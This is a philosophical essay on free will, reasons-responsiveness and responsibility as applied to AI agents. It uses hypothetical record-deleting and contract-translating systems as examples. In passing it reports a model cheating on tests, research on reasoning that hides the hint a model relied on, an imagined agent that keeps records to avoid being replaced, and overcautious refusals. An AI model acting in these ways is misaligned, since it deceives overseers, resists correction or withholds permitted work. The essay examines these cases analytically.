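Buckareff accepts that people making a decision think of themselves as having a two-way power, but he denies that this power is basic. He notes that one-way powers are more varied than the name suggests. For example, a ball's roundness makes it roll on a hard surface and leave a dent in a soft one, and strontium-90 decays without any trigger. A two-way power differs from these because it could have either result under exactly the same conditions, including the agent's reasons.

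He first objects that those reasons then fail to explain what the agent does. Suppose a woman has reasons both to take a job abroad and to stay at home, and she takes the job. If she could have stayed home even with exactly the same reasons, they do not seem to explain why she went. E. J. Lowe, who defended two-way powers, compared philosophers who want a deeper explanation to small children who keep asking "why?". Buckareff thinks the demand is reasonable and that the medieval voluntarists could not meet it either.

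A defender could borrow an answer from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian August Crusius. On Sonja Schierbaum's reading, which *Introduction* summarises, Crusius held that reasons are necessary for a choice but not sufficient. This is plausible when the options are equally good. Someone who must choose between two equally good jobs is not irrational to pick one, even though her reasons favour neither. It is less convincing when her reasons clearly favour one job and she takes the other. Buckareff's objection is strong here, because citing the weaker reasons does not explain why she acted on them.

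His second objection is that basic two-way powers would commit us to substance dualism, the view that minds are at least partly non-physical things. He argues that if such a power is a basic mental property that no combination of physical powers accounts for, then whatever has it is at least partly non-physical. This objection seems less serious, because its conclusion allows for a single living thing with both physical and non-physical properties, which is much less extravagant than a soul that could leave the body. Someone who already believes in basic mental powers might accept that conclusion without much reluctance.

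Buckareff proposes that two-way powers are derivative, meaning that a complex thing has them because of the powers of its parts and how those parts fit together. A person could then have a two-way power even though every power underlying it is one-way. This would preserve much of how we talk about decisions, but not Steward's idea of a new kind of power that arises only in living things.

Defenders also disagree about whether two-way powers are causal. Carr (2025), in *Are Two-Way Powers Causal Powers?*, argues that anyone who thinks these powers are incompatible with determinism must deny that they are causal. She proposes that an agent determines the result of her action without causing it, because the result is part of the action. When a person raises her arm, for example, the arm's going up is part of her raising it. This explains why the arm goes up given that she raises it, but leaves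 open why she raised it.

### Practical wisdom and trained systems

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue for a limit on AI based on another of Aristotle's powers, practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which is the ability to judge correctly what to do in a particular situation. Practical wisdom is a virtue, and Aristotle thought that virtues, unlike the power to heal or harm, could not be used for opposite ends. It also differs from good character, which means reliably having the right feelings and wanting to do the right thing. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a trained system could behave like a nice teenager, who means well and acts well in familiar situations, but they deny that it could have a wise adult's judgement.

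Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A practically wise agent can judge what to do in any situation, including which of several conflicting values matters most there.
2. No rule or set of if-then instructions identifies the wise action in every possible situation.
3. A trained system can act only on rules or on generalisations from its training examples.
4. Generalisations from examples, like habits, are not enough for situations that call for wisdom, because each of these is particular and circumstances keep changing.
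5. Therefore no trained system has practical wisdom.

In one of Groff and Symons's examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day but then gets a chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. A wise adult might think breaking the promise is forgivable, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. More serious conflicts arise in medicine, where respect for one patient may compete with fairness to others. Groff and Symons doubt that developers could train a system to rank these values. They ask whether, if the system needed a third set of examples to decide between respect and fairness, that training would also be subject to ranking.

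The second premise is plausible, and it is a good reason to doubt that programmers could write wisdom into a machine line by line. But it does not show that a machine could not learn wisdom. Nobody can write down a rule for telling cats from dogs in photographs, which is one reason researchers train networks to do it. A trained network carries out a precise calculation, so in one sense it follows a rule, but nobody had to state that rule first.

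"No rule" could mean that no principle a person could state covers every case, or that no mathematical function of the situation matches wise judgement. The geranium example supports the first claim, but the argument depends on the second. If a wise person would give the same verdict on any two situations that were alike in every relevant respect, some function, however complicated, matches her verdicts. Training might never find that function, but the second premise gives no reason to expect that.

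Groff and Symons would reject this reasoning because they hold that practical wisdom, by definition, does not operate through regular sequences. Their conclusion then depends more on a general theory of powers than on how machine learning works. And if irregularity is part of the definition, someone still has to show that wise people have such a power rather than a very complex disposition that gives the right answers.

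Their third premise fits the systems of 2022 and 2023 better than today's. They discuss Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow 19 rules, which did not deliberate about the rules and could not decide between them when they conflicted. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so a model learns from its own attempts as well as from examples. They have also trained some models to reason in writing about their guidelines before answering. Some systems also keep learning while in use. StepLearn, for example, writes lessons and drops those that fail. "Generalisation from examples" would have to be a very broad term to cover all this, and it would then be much less obvious that such generalisation cannot amount to wisdom.

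The worry about ranking values is also not decisive. A single network can learn from cases where respect and fairness both matter, without a separate procedure for ranking them. People do not seem to need an endless series of rankings either, since at some point they simply judge that one consideration matters more.

The argument still has some force, because there are good reasons to doubt that current systems are wise. The most impressive recent results come from fields where answers can be checked, as Lean can check a proof, but no program can check whether it was wise to break a promise. Developers can have people or other models rate a system's moral judgements, but this rewards judgements that the raters approve of, and the raters may not be wise. Groff and Symons predict that trained systems will be conformist, and training on approval could well have that effect. Technical skill also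 does not guarantee good judgement, as GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating on METR's tests suggests. But these doubts do not show that no trained system could be wise, since children also learn from people of uneven wisdom and some of them become wise.

Groff and Symons also deny that calling practical wisdom a disposition helps. They argue that this either reduces wisdom to a mere habit or requires "disposition" to mean something other than a tendency to respond to a stimulus. Yet they allow that a wise person reliably identifies the right course of action, and a capability claim requires little more than that. If a system judged well across a wide range of hard cases, we could say that it can make wise judgements, though its power to do so might not be the one Aristotle described.

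### Sampling and choice

A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, which looks like a two-way power. Suppose a user makes a dubious request, and the model gives "Yes" a 70% probability of being the first word of its answer and "No" a 30% probability. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "Yes" if the number is below 0.7. The model agrees to help if the number is 0.42 and refuses if it is 0.85.

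In most systems, the software calculates that number from a starting value called a seed. If an engineer reruns the model with the same seed, and every other calculation is also the same, she gets the same answer. So when all the prior conditions are fixed, only one answer is possible. The answers vary because the seed varies, though users rarely see the seed.

The engineer could instead get the number from a sample of radium, so that nothing beforehand would determine the answer. On Steward's current view of radium, this would still be chance and not an exercise of a two-way power. The randomness also comes from outside the model. If the engineer set the software to always choose the most probable word, the variation would disappear without any change to the weights. It would be strange if changing that setting could give the model a will or take it away.

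In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that free actions must be undetermined. He thinks free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility, requires acting for reasons and regarding one's actions as one's own. He is surely right that a random draw is not a choice. Sampling makes a model less predictable, but it does not involve weighing reasons or endorsing the result.

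Keshet also argues more broadly that language models are not morally responsible for anything. On his account, responsibility requires the ability to make commitments. An agent that makes commitments must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to recognise its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's text. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

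He extends the argument to models that write out their reasoning, since they produce the intermediate steps in the same way as any other text. A system may generate several answers and pick the most common one, but it can do this by counting, without recognising anything as a reason.

The best reply is that a model might still be able to choose, even though sampling is not choosing. At each step, the software draws a random number only after the model has set the probabilities. Suppose the user adds that the information would help him hurt someone, and the probability of "Yes" falls from 70% to 5%. If irrelevant additions make no difference, then the model was sensitive to a reason before the draw. Similarly, a person might decide to help a friend for good reasons and then toss a coin to choose between two equally good ways of doing it, which would not make her decision to help random.

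Keshet answers a related objection by saying that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But both may govern it. Explaining a person's decision by how her neurons fired does not show that she had no reason for it. Keshet also says that developers use sampling only when the model is in use, but reinforcement learning relies on sampling the model's own answers during training. A model's tendency to give one answer over another may therefore depend partly on how its earlier attempts turned out.

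This reply is most useful to philosophers who tie responsibility to guidance control, since they do not require a two-way power. Guidance control roughly means acting from a process that is one's own and responds to reasons. But a fall from 70% to 5% shows only that the model's output is sensitive to a consideration. Keshet can still ask whether the model recognises that consideration as a reason, and whether the process is the model's own.

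## Whether AI decisions respond to reasons

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza rely on guidance control to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, contrasts guidance control with regulative control, which, like a two-way power, requires that the agent really could have done something else. Guidance control depends only on the process that actually led to the action. The theory therefore allows a computer's decisions to respond to reasons even if its program and input determine them all.

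In the definition that Todd and Tognazzini (2008) give in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the process that produced it meets two conditions:

1. The process is the agent's own.
2. The process is moderately responsive to reasons.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Fischer and Ravizza call the process a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism describes it as the narrow range of a person's features that actually helped to cause what he did. When Frank Zappa plays the banjo of his own free will, his belief that chickens have feathers is not part of the mechanism because it doesn't help cause him to play. Black, who stands ready to interfere with Jones's brain but never has to, is not part of Jones's mechanism either. To find out whether the process that led Jones to kill Smith responds to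 reasons, we leave Black out, hold Jones's own deliberation fixed, and ask what it would have led to if Jones had had other reasons.

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests the theory against research on autism, sets out the options for how responsive a mechanism must be. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. This standard is too strict, because a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong but steals out of weakness does not meet it, and he is surely responsible for the theft.

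A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise. This condition is too weak. A shoplifter could meet it even if he would hold back only when a teenager at the café next door was reading a certain novel, which he would take as a reason not to steal. Someone whose restraint depended on that would hardly be in control of himself.

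Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to set different standards for recognising reasons, which they call receptivity, and for acting on them, which they call reactivity. A mechanism is moderately responsive if and only if it is:

1. regularly receptive, meaning that there are possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and these scenarios form an understandable pattern; and
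2. weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one such scenario the agent does otherwise for that reason.

The reasons that an agent recognises must form a pattern. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate this with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose he would have seen a price of $5 million, but not $6 million, as sufficient reason not to buy it. He recognises one good reason, but he does not seem to understand what makes it a reason. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who checks for a pattern by asking the agent about many actual and hypothetical cases. The answers must make sense to someone who knows the agent's values and beliefs, and they must be at least minimally grounded in reality. Some of the reasons that the agent recognises must also be moral ones.

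Fischer and Ravizza require only one instance of reactivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece". They hold that a mechanism that can turn one reason to do otherwise into action can do so with every such reason. They do not think the same about receptivity, since people can recognize some reasons and miss others.

The ownership condition concerns how the agent regards the process. According to Fischer, people make the process their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A person does this when she sees that her choices have effects in the world, accepts that others may fairly resent or praise her for them, and bases both views appropriately on the evidence. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of Phil, who is convinced by argument that nobody is responsible for anything. Phil no longer thinks it is fair for others to resent him, yet he goes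 on living and choosing much as before. Fischer was unsure what to say about Phil but was willing to drop the requirement about resentment and praise.

It is hard to say whether an AI system could meet the ownership condition. A developer could train a chatbot to say that it takes responsibility for its answers, but it would say so because of the training, not because of evidence about what its answers do. A system that checks whether its commands have worked, and changes its plans when they have not, comes closer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, mentions drugs, manipulation and brainwashing as influences that can undermine ownership. Shaping by someone else can't be enough to undermine it, since parents also shape how a child makes decisions when they choose which tendencies to encourage. A sceptic who wanted to add training to the list would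 therefore need a further reason.

### The man who would leave home only in a fire

Mele also disputed the claim that weak reactivity is enough. His example is Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, although his family has begged him to and offered him many incentives. He misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred fears fire even more than going out, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. So there is a scenario in which he recognises a sufficient reason to leave and acts on it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore seems to imply that he is responsible for staying at home. Mele doubts that he is, provided that Fred is not to blame for his phobia.

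In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept the implication. They say that Fred is responsible for missing the wedding but not necessarily blameworthy, and they would not be inclined to blame him. People can be responsible for things that deserve neither praise nor blame. They call Fred responsible to distinguish him from someone whose urges are literally irresistible, or whose brain a scientist is controlling.

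That difference is real, but the reply depends heavily on the idea that reactivity is all of a piece, meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Fischer and Ravizza infer from Fred's flight from the fire that he could also have responded to the wedding invitation. Ten years of failed incentives suggest that he could not. They could have argued instead that a fire would set off a different mechanism, panic, so his escape would reveal nothing about the deliberation that normally keeps him indoors. But then they would need a principled way to tell mechanisms apart, since one could say that almost any strong reason switches the mechanism.

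Fischer later became more willing to compromise. In 2006 he said the theory could adopt a stricter condition, with "spheres of responsiveness", so that a reaction in some remote and drastic scenario would not count. He admitted that it would be hard to say exactly where the outer spheres begin.

We could also measure reactivity by degree. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) compare two friends who each fail to collect you from the airport. Marcia is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch, while Thomas wants to watch a film he has already seen. Both would have left home for a million dollars, or if they had smelled smoke. Coates and Swenson propose that someone is more reactive the less things would have to change for her to act on a sufficient reason. Thomas would presumably have come for much less than a million dollars, so he is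 more reactive than Marcia and more to blame. Fred is less reactive than either. This seems the best treatment of his case, because nobody can draw a sharp line between being reactive and not being reactive, and measuring by degree doesn't require one.

### An agent that deletes old records

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to delete all customer records that are more than seven years old. She has the authority to ask, the law no longer requires the company to keep them, and nobody needs them. The agent deletes them. An evaluator then restores the records and repeats the request five times, changing one fact each time:

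1. A court has ordered the company to keep the records as evidence.
2. Some customers have guarantees that are still in force and that only these records can prove.
3. The request comes from a contractor with no authority over the records.
4. The folder has the name "Green" instead of "Blue".
5. The request arrives on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

The agent can discover each of these facts before it acts. The first three give it sufficient reason not to delete the records, or at least to ask someone first, and the other two make no difference to what it should do. The evaluator's method resembles the test for whether an output is directed at a task, except that the relevant changes now affect what there is reason to do. These are the results for four imaginary agents:

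| Change | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | Stops | Stops | Deletes | Stops |
| Guarantees | Stops | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| No authority | Stops | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Folder name | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Stops |
| Day of the week | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

Agent A's decisions are what we would expect from a process that is both receptive and reactive to reasons. Agent D obeys the court order, but its decisions don't fit such a process because it also stops for a folder called "Green", which is not a reason to stop. Its pattern of responses is therefore poorly grounded in reality, and it may have obeyed the court order by coincidence.

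Agent C might have missed the three reasons, or it might have recognised them and gone ahead anyway. Its decisions are the same either way, so the evaluator has to look for other evidence, such as Agent C's answers in an interview like Fischer and Ravizza's. If Agent C can explain that a court order is a sufficient reason to keep records, and that an order covering all of them is at least as good a reason as an order covering a few, it appears to be receptive, though it has not yet shown any reactivity.

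Agent B is the most awkward case for the theory. Suppose it answers every interview question correctly and says that it should not delete records that customers still need. It is then regularly receptive, and because it stops for the court order, it is also weakly reactive. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard it is moderately responsive, like the weak-willed shoplifter. It would still meet the standard if it ignored the court order and stopped only on learning that the deletion would kill someone. It would then be the counterpart of Fred, and no sensible company would give it access to its files. Whatever we say about responsibility, someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how strong a reason must be for the agent to act on it.

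The idea that an agent able to react to one reason can react to any other is also less plausible for AI systems than for people. A developer might train an agent to stop whenever it reads about legal proceedings and never train it to act on anything else. Stopping in response to a court order would then be no evidence that the agent could act on a customer's guarantee.

Because most language models choose words partly at random, the evaluator would have to run each case many times. Suppose an agent stops in 2 out of 100 runs when nothing is wrong, and also in 2 out of 100 when there is a court order. In those last 2 runs it receives the order and stops, but not because of the order. If it instead stops in 97 out of 100 runs with the order, the order is causing it to stop. Such systems would trivially satisfy weak reactivity if it didn't require the agent to do otherwise for that reason.

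She also has to decide which process she is testing. If software outside the model checks a register of court orders and blocks the command, she learns nothing about the model's own decision. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) counts this among the main obstacles to applying the theory to AI, since it is unclear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's action or tell whether that mechanism is sensitive enough to reasons.

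### Blind spots

An agent who usually responds to reasons may still be unable to recognise a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes refrains for that reason. Inexplicably, he cannot recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see, even though his mechanism is receptive to reasons in nearly every other case and reactive to them in at least one.

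Fischer and Ravizza could say that Tony's pattern is too odd to be understandable. Todd and Tognazzini answer that he would then not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that it will hurt her. They also consider the suggestion that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the others. This has some appeal, because if a friend admits that he should have kept a promise to Jim but claims he can't see why he should keep one to Jill, we suspect him of being obstinate. But the problem returns if we imagine a Tony who can't recognise pain as a reason at all but can recognise every other type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that actually applies.

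Their conclusion matters more for AI systems than for people, because AI systems can have stranger blind spots. A record-keeping agent might recognise a guarantee every time it appears in English but overlook the same guarantee in Welsh. A high score on a thousand English records would then be a poor guide to whether the agent could have recognised the reason to keep a particular customer's file. An evaluator who wants to explain a single bad decision should therefore vary the facts of that case instead of relying on the agent's overall performance.

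### Experiments on models' decisions

In some experiments, models have resembled Agent D, changing their decisions when nothing relevant had changed. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to people in the United States. In a preregistered study with 474 people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. The people showed no such bias. The models also preferred doing nothing to acting more strongly than people did. By comparing versions of a model with and without the extra training that turns it into a chatbot, the researchers traced both biases to that training.

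In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar fault in factual judgements. They asked models questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate of such pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. The arguments in these pairs cannot all have been the reasons for the answers, because the model gave the same answer whichever way round the question was. The low rates for the stronger models suggest that this fault is not inherent to language models.

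Even when a consideration affects a model's answer, the model may not state it. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or the answer itself hidden in the question's formatting data. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

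In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

A professor's opinion is quite a good reason to favour an answer, so a model that switches because of it may be responding well to the evidence, and the fault lies in its account of why it switched. For the evaluator with the deletion agents, an interview is therefore weak evidence of why an agent acted. Agent A might stop because of the court order but write that it stopped because the folder was large. People also give confident and mistaken explanations of their own choices, so such errors don't show that a decision had no reasons behind it. But because agents can make them, she should compare what the agent says with how its decisions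 change, and trust the changes where the two conflict.

Developers have since replaced the models used in these three experiments, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Järviniemi and colleagues more recently found that strategic features of a scenario predicted misbehaviour about as well as the other features did. This does not show that models treat relevant and irrelevant facts alike, because the other features included both the date, which is usually irrelevant, and instructions to behave well, which are a strong reason to do so. Testing how well a model distinguishes reasons from irrelevant facts would require sorting the features by whether they ought to affect the decision.

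### Acting on a reason as a reason

A thermostat's behaviour changes with the temperature of a room, which is relevant to its task, and not with the colour of the walls, which is irrelevant. But nobody thinks that the cold is its reason for switching on the heating. Agent A might be no different, because a programmer could produce its whole column in the table with three instructions, one for court orders, one for guarantees and one for authority.

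More demanding tests can rule out simple explanations of this kind. The evaluator could tell Agent A that the court lifted its order yesterday, in which case it should delete the records. She could add that a customer has a legal right to have her data erased, and see whether the agent looks for a way to respect both the right and the order. She could also introduce a reason that nobody anticipated. An agent that does well across many such cases must be tracking how considerations bear on one another, which is most of what Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer wants to know. *reasons responsiveness and the challenge of irrelevance* notes that philosophers usually understand responsiveness by what the agent would do across a range of possible scenarios. On such accounts, behaviour under varied conditions is the right kind of evidence.

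Some philosophers ask for more. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rejects the idea that a system either is or is not an agent, and describes five dimensions on which systems can differ:

- goal-directedness, or pursuing certain states in many situations
- autonomy, or starting to act without a prompt and learning about the world
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
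- planning over longer periods
- intentionality, or acting for reasons

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. The agent with access to the company's files has more efficacy than a chatbot that only produces text, but neither is very autonomous if it waits for someone's request. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also describes agency as a profile of several capacities, and treats self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms as part of its more sophisticated forms.

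Dung requires more for intentionality than some others do. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that certain reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, because they represent what would follow from each action and how good the result would be, and choose on that basis. Dung replies that this is only an advanced form of goal-directedness. He thinks a system has reasons of its own if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them. By "beliefs" he means states that carry information, combine flexibly with other such states and with different goals, and change in the light of new evidence. He thinks some present or near-future systems might have such states, but his own examples of beings that act for reasons are humans and perhaps intelligent animals.

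Dung leaves open whether acting for a reason requires reflection, which seems wise. A woman who grabs a child about to step into traffic acts for an excellent reason without reflecting on it. She could reflect on it later, but that ability probably doesn't make the danger her reason for grabbing the child. Dung also leaves open whether acting for reasons requires consciousness. If it does, no pattern of decisions could settle whether an AI system acts for reasons unless we also knew which patterns only a conscious being could produce.

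Fleig-Goldstein asks what would make an AI system accountable, and argues that developers are wrong to train systems merely to conform to rules. Conformity is not necessary for accountability, because we hold someone accountable for a wrong only when she has failed to conform. It is also not sufficient, because a system may comply with a norm it is not committed to. Drawing on several earlier philosophers, he argues that accountability depends instead on whether those who make errors can come to see them as errors and respond appropriately.

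Suppose the deletion agent deletes records despite a court order, and the manager points out the mistake. The agent apologises, tries to restore the files and checks for court orders from then on. It seems to recognise its error, but many chatbots also apologise when they have done nothing wrong. To test this, the evaluator should also tell the agent that a correct decision was a mistake. If it apologises just as readily, its apologies are responses to criticism, whether or not the criticism is right. If it defends the correct decision and explains what made the other one wrong, we have better evidence that it can tell its errors from its successes.

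Fleig-Goldstein doubts that we will be able to settle the question in the foreseeable future by finding the agent's beliefs about what it ought to do. He cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, which are simple programs trained to detect from a model's internal states whether it takes a sentence to be true. They found that probes can fail on something as basic as the negation of a sentence. He therefore proposes a behavioural criterion called meta-reflection. A system has it with respect to a goal if, when its own limits change, it changes its way of thinking to keep doing as well as those limits allow. For example, if the record-keeping agent could no longer hold every file in its context, it might start searching for legal notices first. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to a norm.

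Meta-reflection seems to be good evidence that a goal matters to how a system works, since the system protects the goal when its usual method fails. It is less clearly sufficient for accountability. A chess program might search more selectively when its memory runs low and still play as well as it can, but it would be strange to say that it thinks it ought to win. Fleig-Goldstein can answer that commitments vary in strength and that the program's is very weak. But maintaining performance seems different from regarding failure as wrong, and the criterion measures the first more directly.

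His pessimism about looking inside models may also go too far. Researchers could test whether a court order influenced a decision without identifying a belief, by altering the internal states that carry the information about the order and checking whether the agent still stops. This could reveal that an agent stops because of the folder's size and only mentions the order afterwards. But the test would show only which information caused the decision, and the thermostat's decision is also caused by information. At present, experiments can at most show that a system's decisions depend on the right considerations, in combinations it has not met before, and that its account of those decisions is accurate. Anyone who thinks that acting for a reason takes more than this has to say what else it takes and why people's behaviour is better evidence of it.

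### Tracking human reasons

A company may be able to use an agent responsibly without knowing any of this. Fischer and Ravizza's theory has also inspired an account of AI, called "meaningful human control", that does not depend on whether machines have reasons. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a person who merely supervised a very fast system could not control it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory in 2018, with two conditions that Kozlovski explains.

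The first condition, tracking, adapts the idea of responsiveness. It requires a decision-making system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. A self-driving car, for example, should take account of its passenger's wish to get home for a football match, but also of her wish to arrive safely and of the traffic laws. "System" here covers more than software, and for a car it includes the people who operate it, the traffic around it and the legal arrangements that govern it.

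The second condition, tracing, adapts the idea of ownership. It requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for what it does. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and people disagreed about whether to hold the test driver, the engineers, the company or the lawmakers responsible. Naming the driver in advance as the responsible person is not enough to meet the tracing condition, because the company must also give her the training and the technical means to act on her responsibility.

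A system can track human reasons even if the AI agent in it has no reasons of its own, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Agent C, which deletes records whatever the facts, can only propose deletions, and a records officer checks each proposal against court orders and guarantees. The whole arrangement tracks the relevant human reasons, although Agent C responds to none of them. Now suppose that another agent quietly keeps any record that could help it to avoid being replaced. It may be highly responsive to considerations that favour its own goal, and it might even have reasons in Dung's sense, but the company has less control over its files. Evidence that a system is under meaningful human control is therefore not evidence that the agent acts for reasons, and an agent that did act for reasons could be harder to control.

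The officer also needs enough information to judge the recommendation. Kozlovski discusses an example from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a job applicant on the advice of a hiring program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert justifiably trusts it because it is officially accredited and does not show how it reaches its recommendations. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not accountable for the discrimination because he lacked sufficient access to what he was doing. A records officer who sees only the words "safe to delete" is in the same position, so her approval adds little control.

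Kozlovski's own concern is that human reasons do not always favour one option. Suppose deleting the old records would protect former customers' privacy, while keeping them would help researchers trace the effects of a faulty product, and neither consideration outweighs the other. Then no answer tracks the reasons best. If the agent picks one anyway and presents it as a recommendation, the manager may think the reasons settled the matter when the agent's choice did. It would be better for the agent to tell her that the reasons do not decide the case, and to let her choose.

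## Whether capabilities and reason-responsive decisions can be ascribed together

Suppose a law firm uses an AI system to translate German contracts into English. An employee in the accounts department uploads a contract and asks for a translation. A German clause on page 14 forbids the firm from showing the terms to anyone outside its legal department. The system replies that it can't translate the contract for her because it is confidential.

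Someone describing this exchange might say that the system can translate the contract, that it will not, and that it declined for a reason. The system's "can't" does not contradict the first claim, because it expresses a lack of permission. The second claim concerns its propensity, and the third explains the refusal. Applied to this case, five positions seem to imply the following:

| Position | It can translate the contract | It will not | It declined for a reason |
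|---|---|---|---|
| Harding and Sharadin | Yes, if its attempts at such contracts reliably succeed under some conditions | The refusal is not an attempt, so it does not count against the capability | Their analysis leaves this open |
| Vihvelin | Yes, if it has the right bundle of dispositions | It has those dispositions but does not exercise them | Yes, if further dispositions to decide in response to beliefs and desires led to the refusal |
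| Fischer and Ravizza | Perhaps, but control does not depend on it | The process that actually operated led to a refusal | Yes, if that process responds to reasons |
| Steward | Yes, but perhaps only as a drug can cure malaria | This is a forecast about a mechanism | No, if earlier conditions had already settled the outcome |
| Keshet | Yes, in that it produces good translations | A refusal was the more probable output | No, because it does not recognise anything as a reason |

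All of these positions are compatible with the claim that the system can translate, at least in the general sense of "can", but they disagree about the last column.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

People ordinarily hold someone responsible for failing to exercise a rational capacity, but not for lacking one. Smith's *Rational Capacities* starts from this distinction and credits Gary Watson with showing that an unexercised capacity is harder to make sense of than it looks. Hieronymi's *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (2007) describes Watson's puzzle as how to distinguish recklessness, weakness of will and compulsion, since all three can lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, an accountant who asks an AI system to translate a German contract might get the same reply from a system that cannot translate German as from one that can but will not translate this contract.

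An evaluator could first have the system translate 100 public contracts of similar length and difficulty. If it translates 95 of them well, inability probably does not explain the refusal, though this contract might be unusually hard. She can rule that out by using the same contract and changing only who asks. If the system translates it well for one of the firm's lawyers but still declines for the accountant, inability cannot explain the difference, because the text was equally hard both times.

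If the system also declines to translate for the lawyer, the evidence is less clear. The system may be overcautious, or training may have led it to mention confidentiality whenever it would otherwise translate badly. To find out which, the evaluator could ask it to translate a public leaflet from a language it hardly knows. If it calls the leaflet confidential too, she should stop trusting its explanations.

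A refusal can be evidence of ability. Suppose a system asked to translate German contracts into English declines those that restrict who may see them but translates those that merely mention confidentiality. To do this reliably without any English label, it must understand a good deal of German. Such refusals are still weaker evidence of the ability to translate than a good translation is, since someone can read German well and write poor English.

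Some refusals are hard to classify even with plenty of evidence. The man with a horror of red sweets cannot bring himself to take one, although nothing is wrong with his arm. When the Church asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticism of it, he allegedly said that he could do no other. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List argues that Luther was able to do so, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

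The difference between Luther and the man with the phobia suggests also testing whether the refusal ends once it no longer serves a purpose. If the parties publish the contract and the system then translates it for anyone, its earlier refusal was more like Luther's. If it still refuses, whatever permission or explanation it is given, the refusal is more like a phobia. Even that would show at most that the system cannot attempt this translation, and it might still translate other contracts very well.

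### Four combinations

Being able to translate and responding to reasons about confidentiality are logically independent, as four imaginary systems show:

- **Capable and responsive:** The first system translates well, declines when the accountant asks for the confidential contract, and translates it when a lawyer asks.
- **Capable only:** The second translates equally well but ignores every restriction on who may see a contract.
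- **Responsive but incapable:** The third reads an English notice listing who may see the contract and correctly declines the accountant's request. It accepts the lawyer's request, but its translation is nonsense.
- **Neither:** The fourth produces nonsense for everyone and ignores the notice.

Since all four are possible, we cannot infer whether a system responds to these reasons from whether it can translate, or vice versa. But responding to reasons still requires some capabilities. The third system, for example, must be able to read the notice and work out who is asking.

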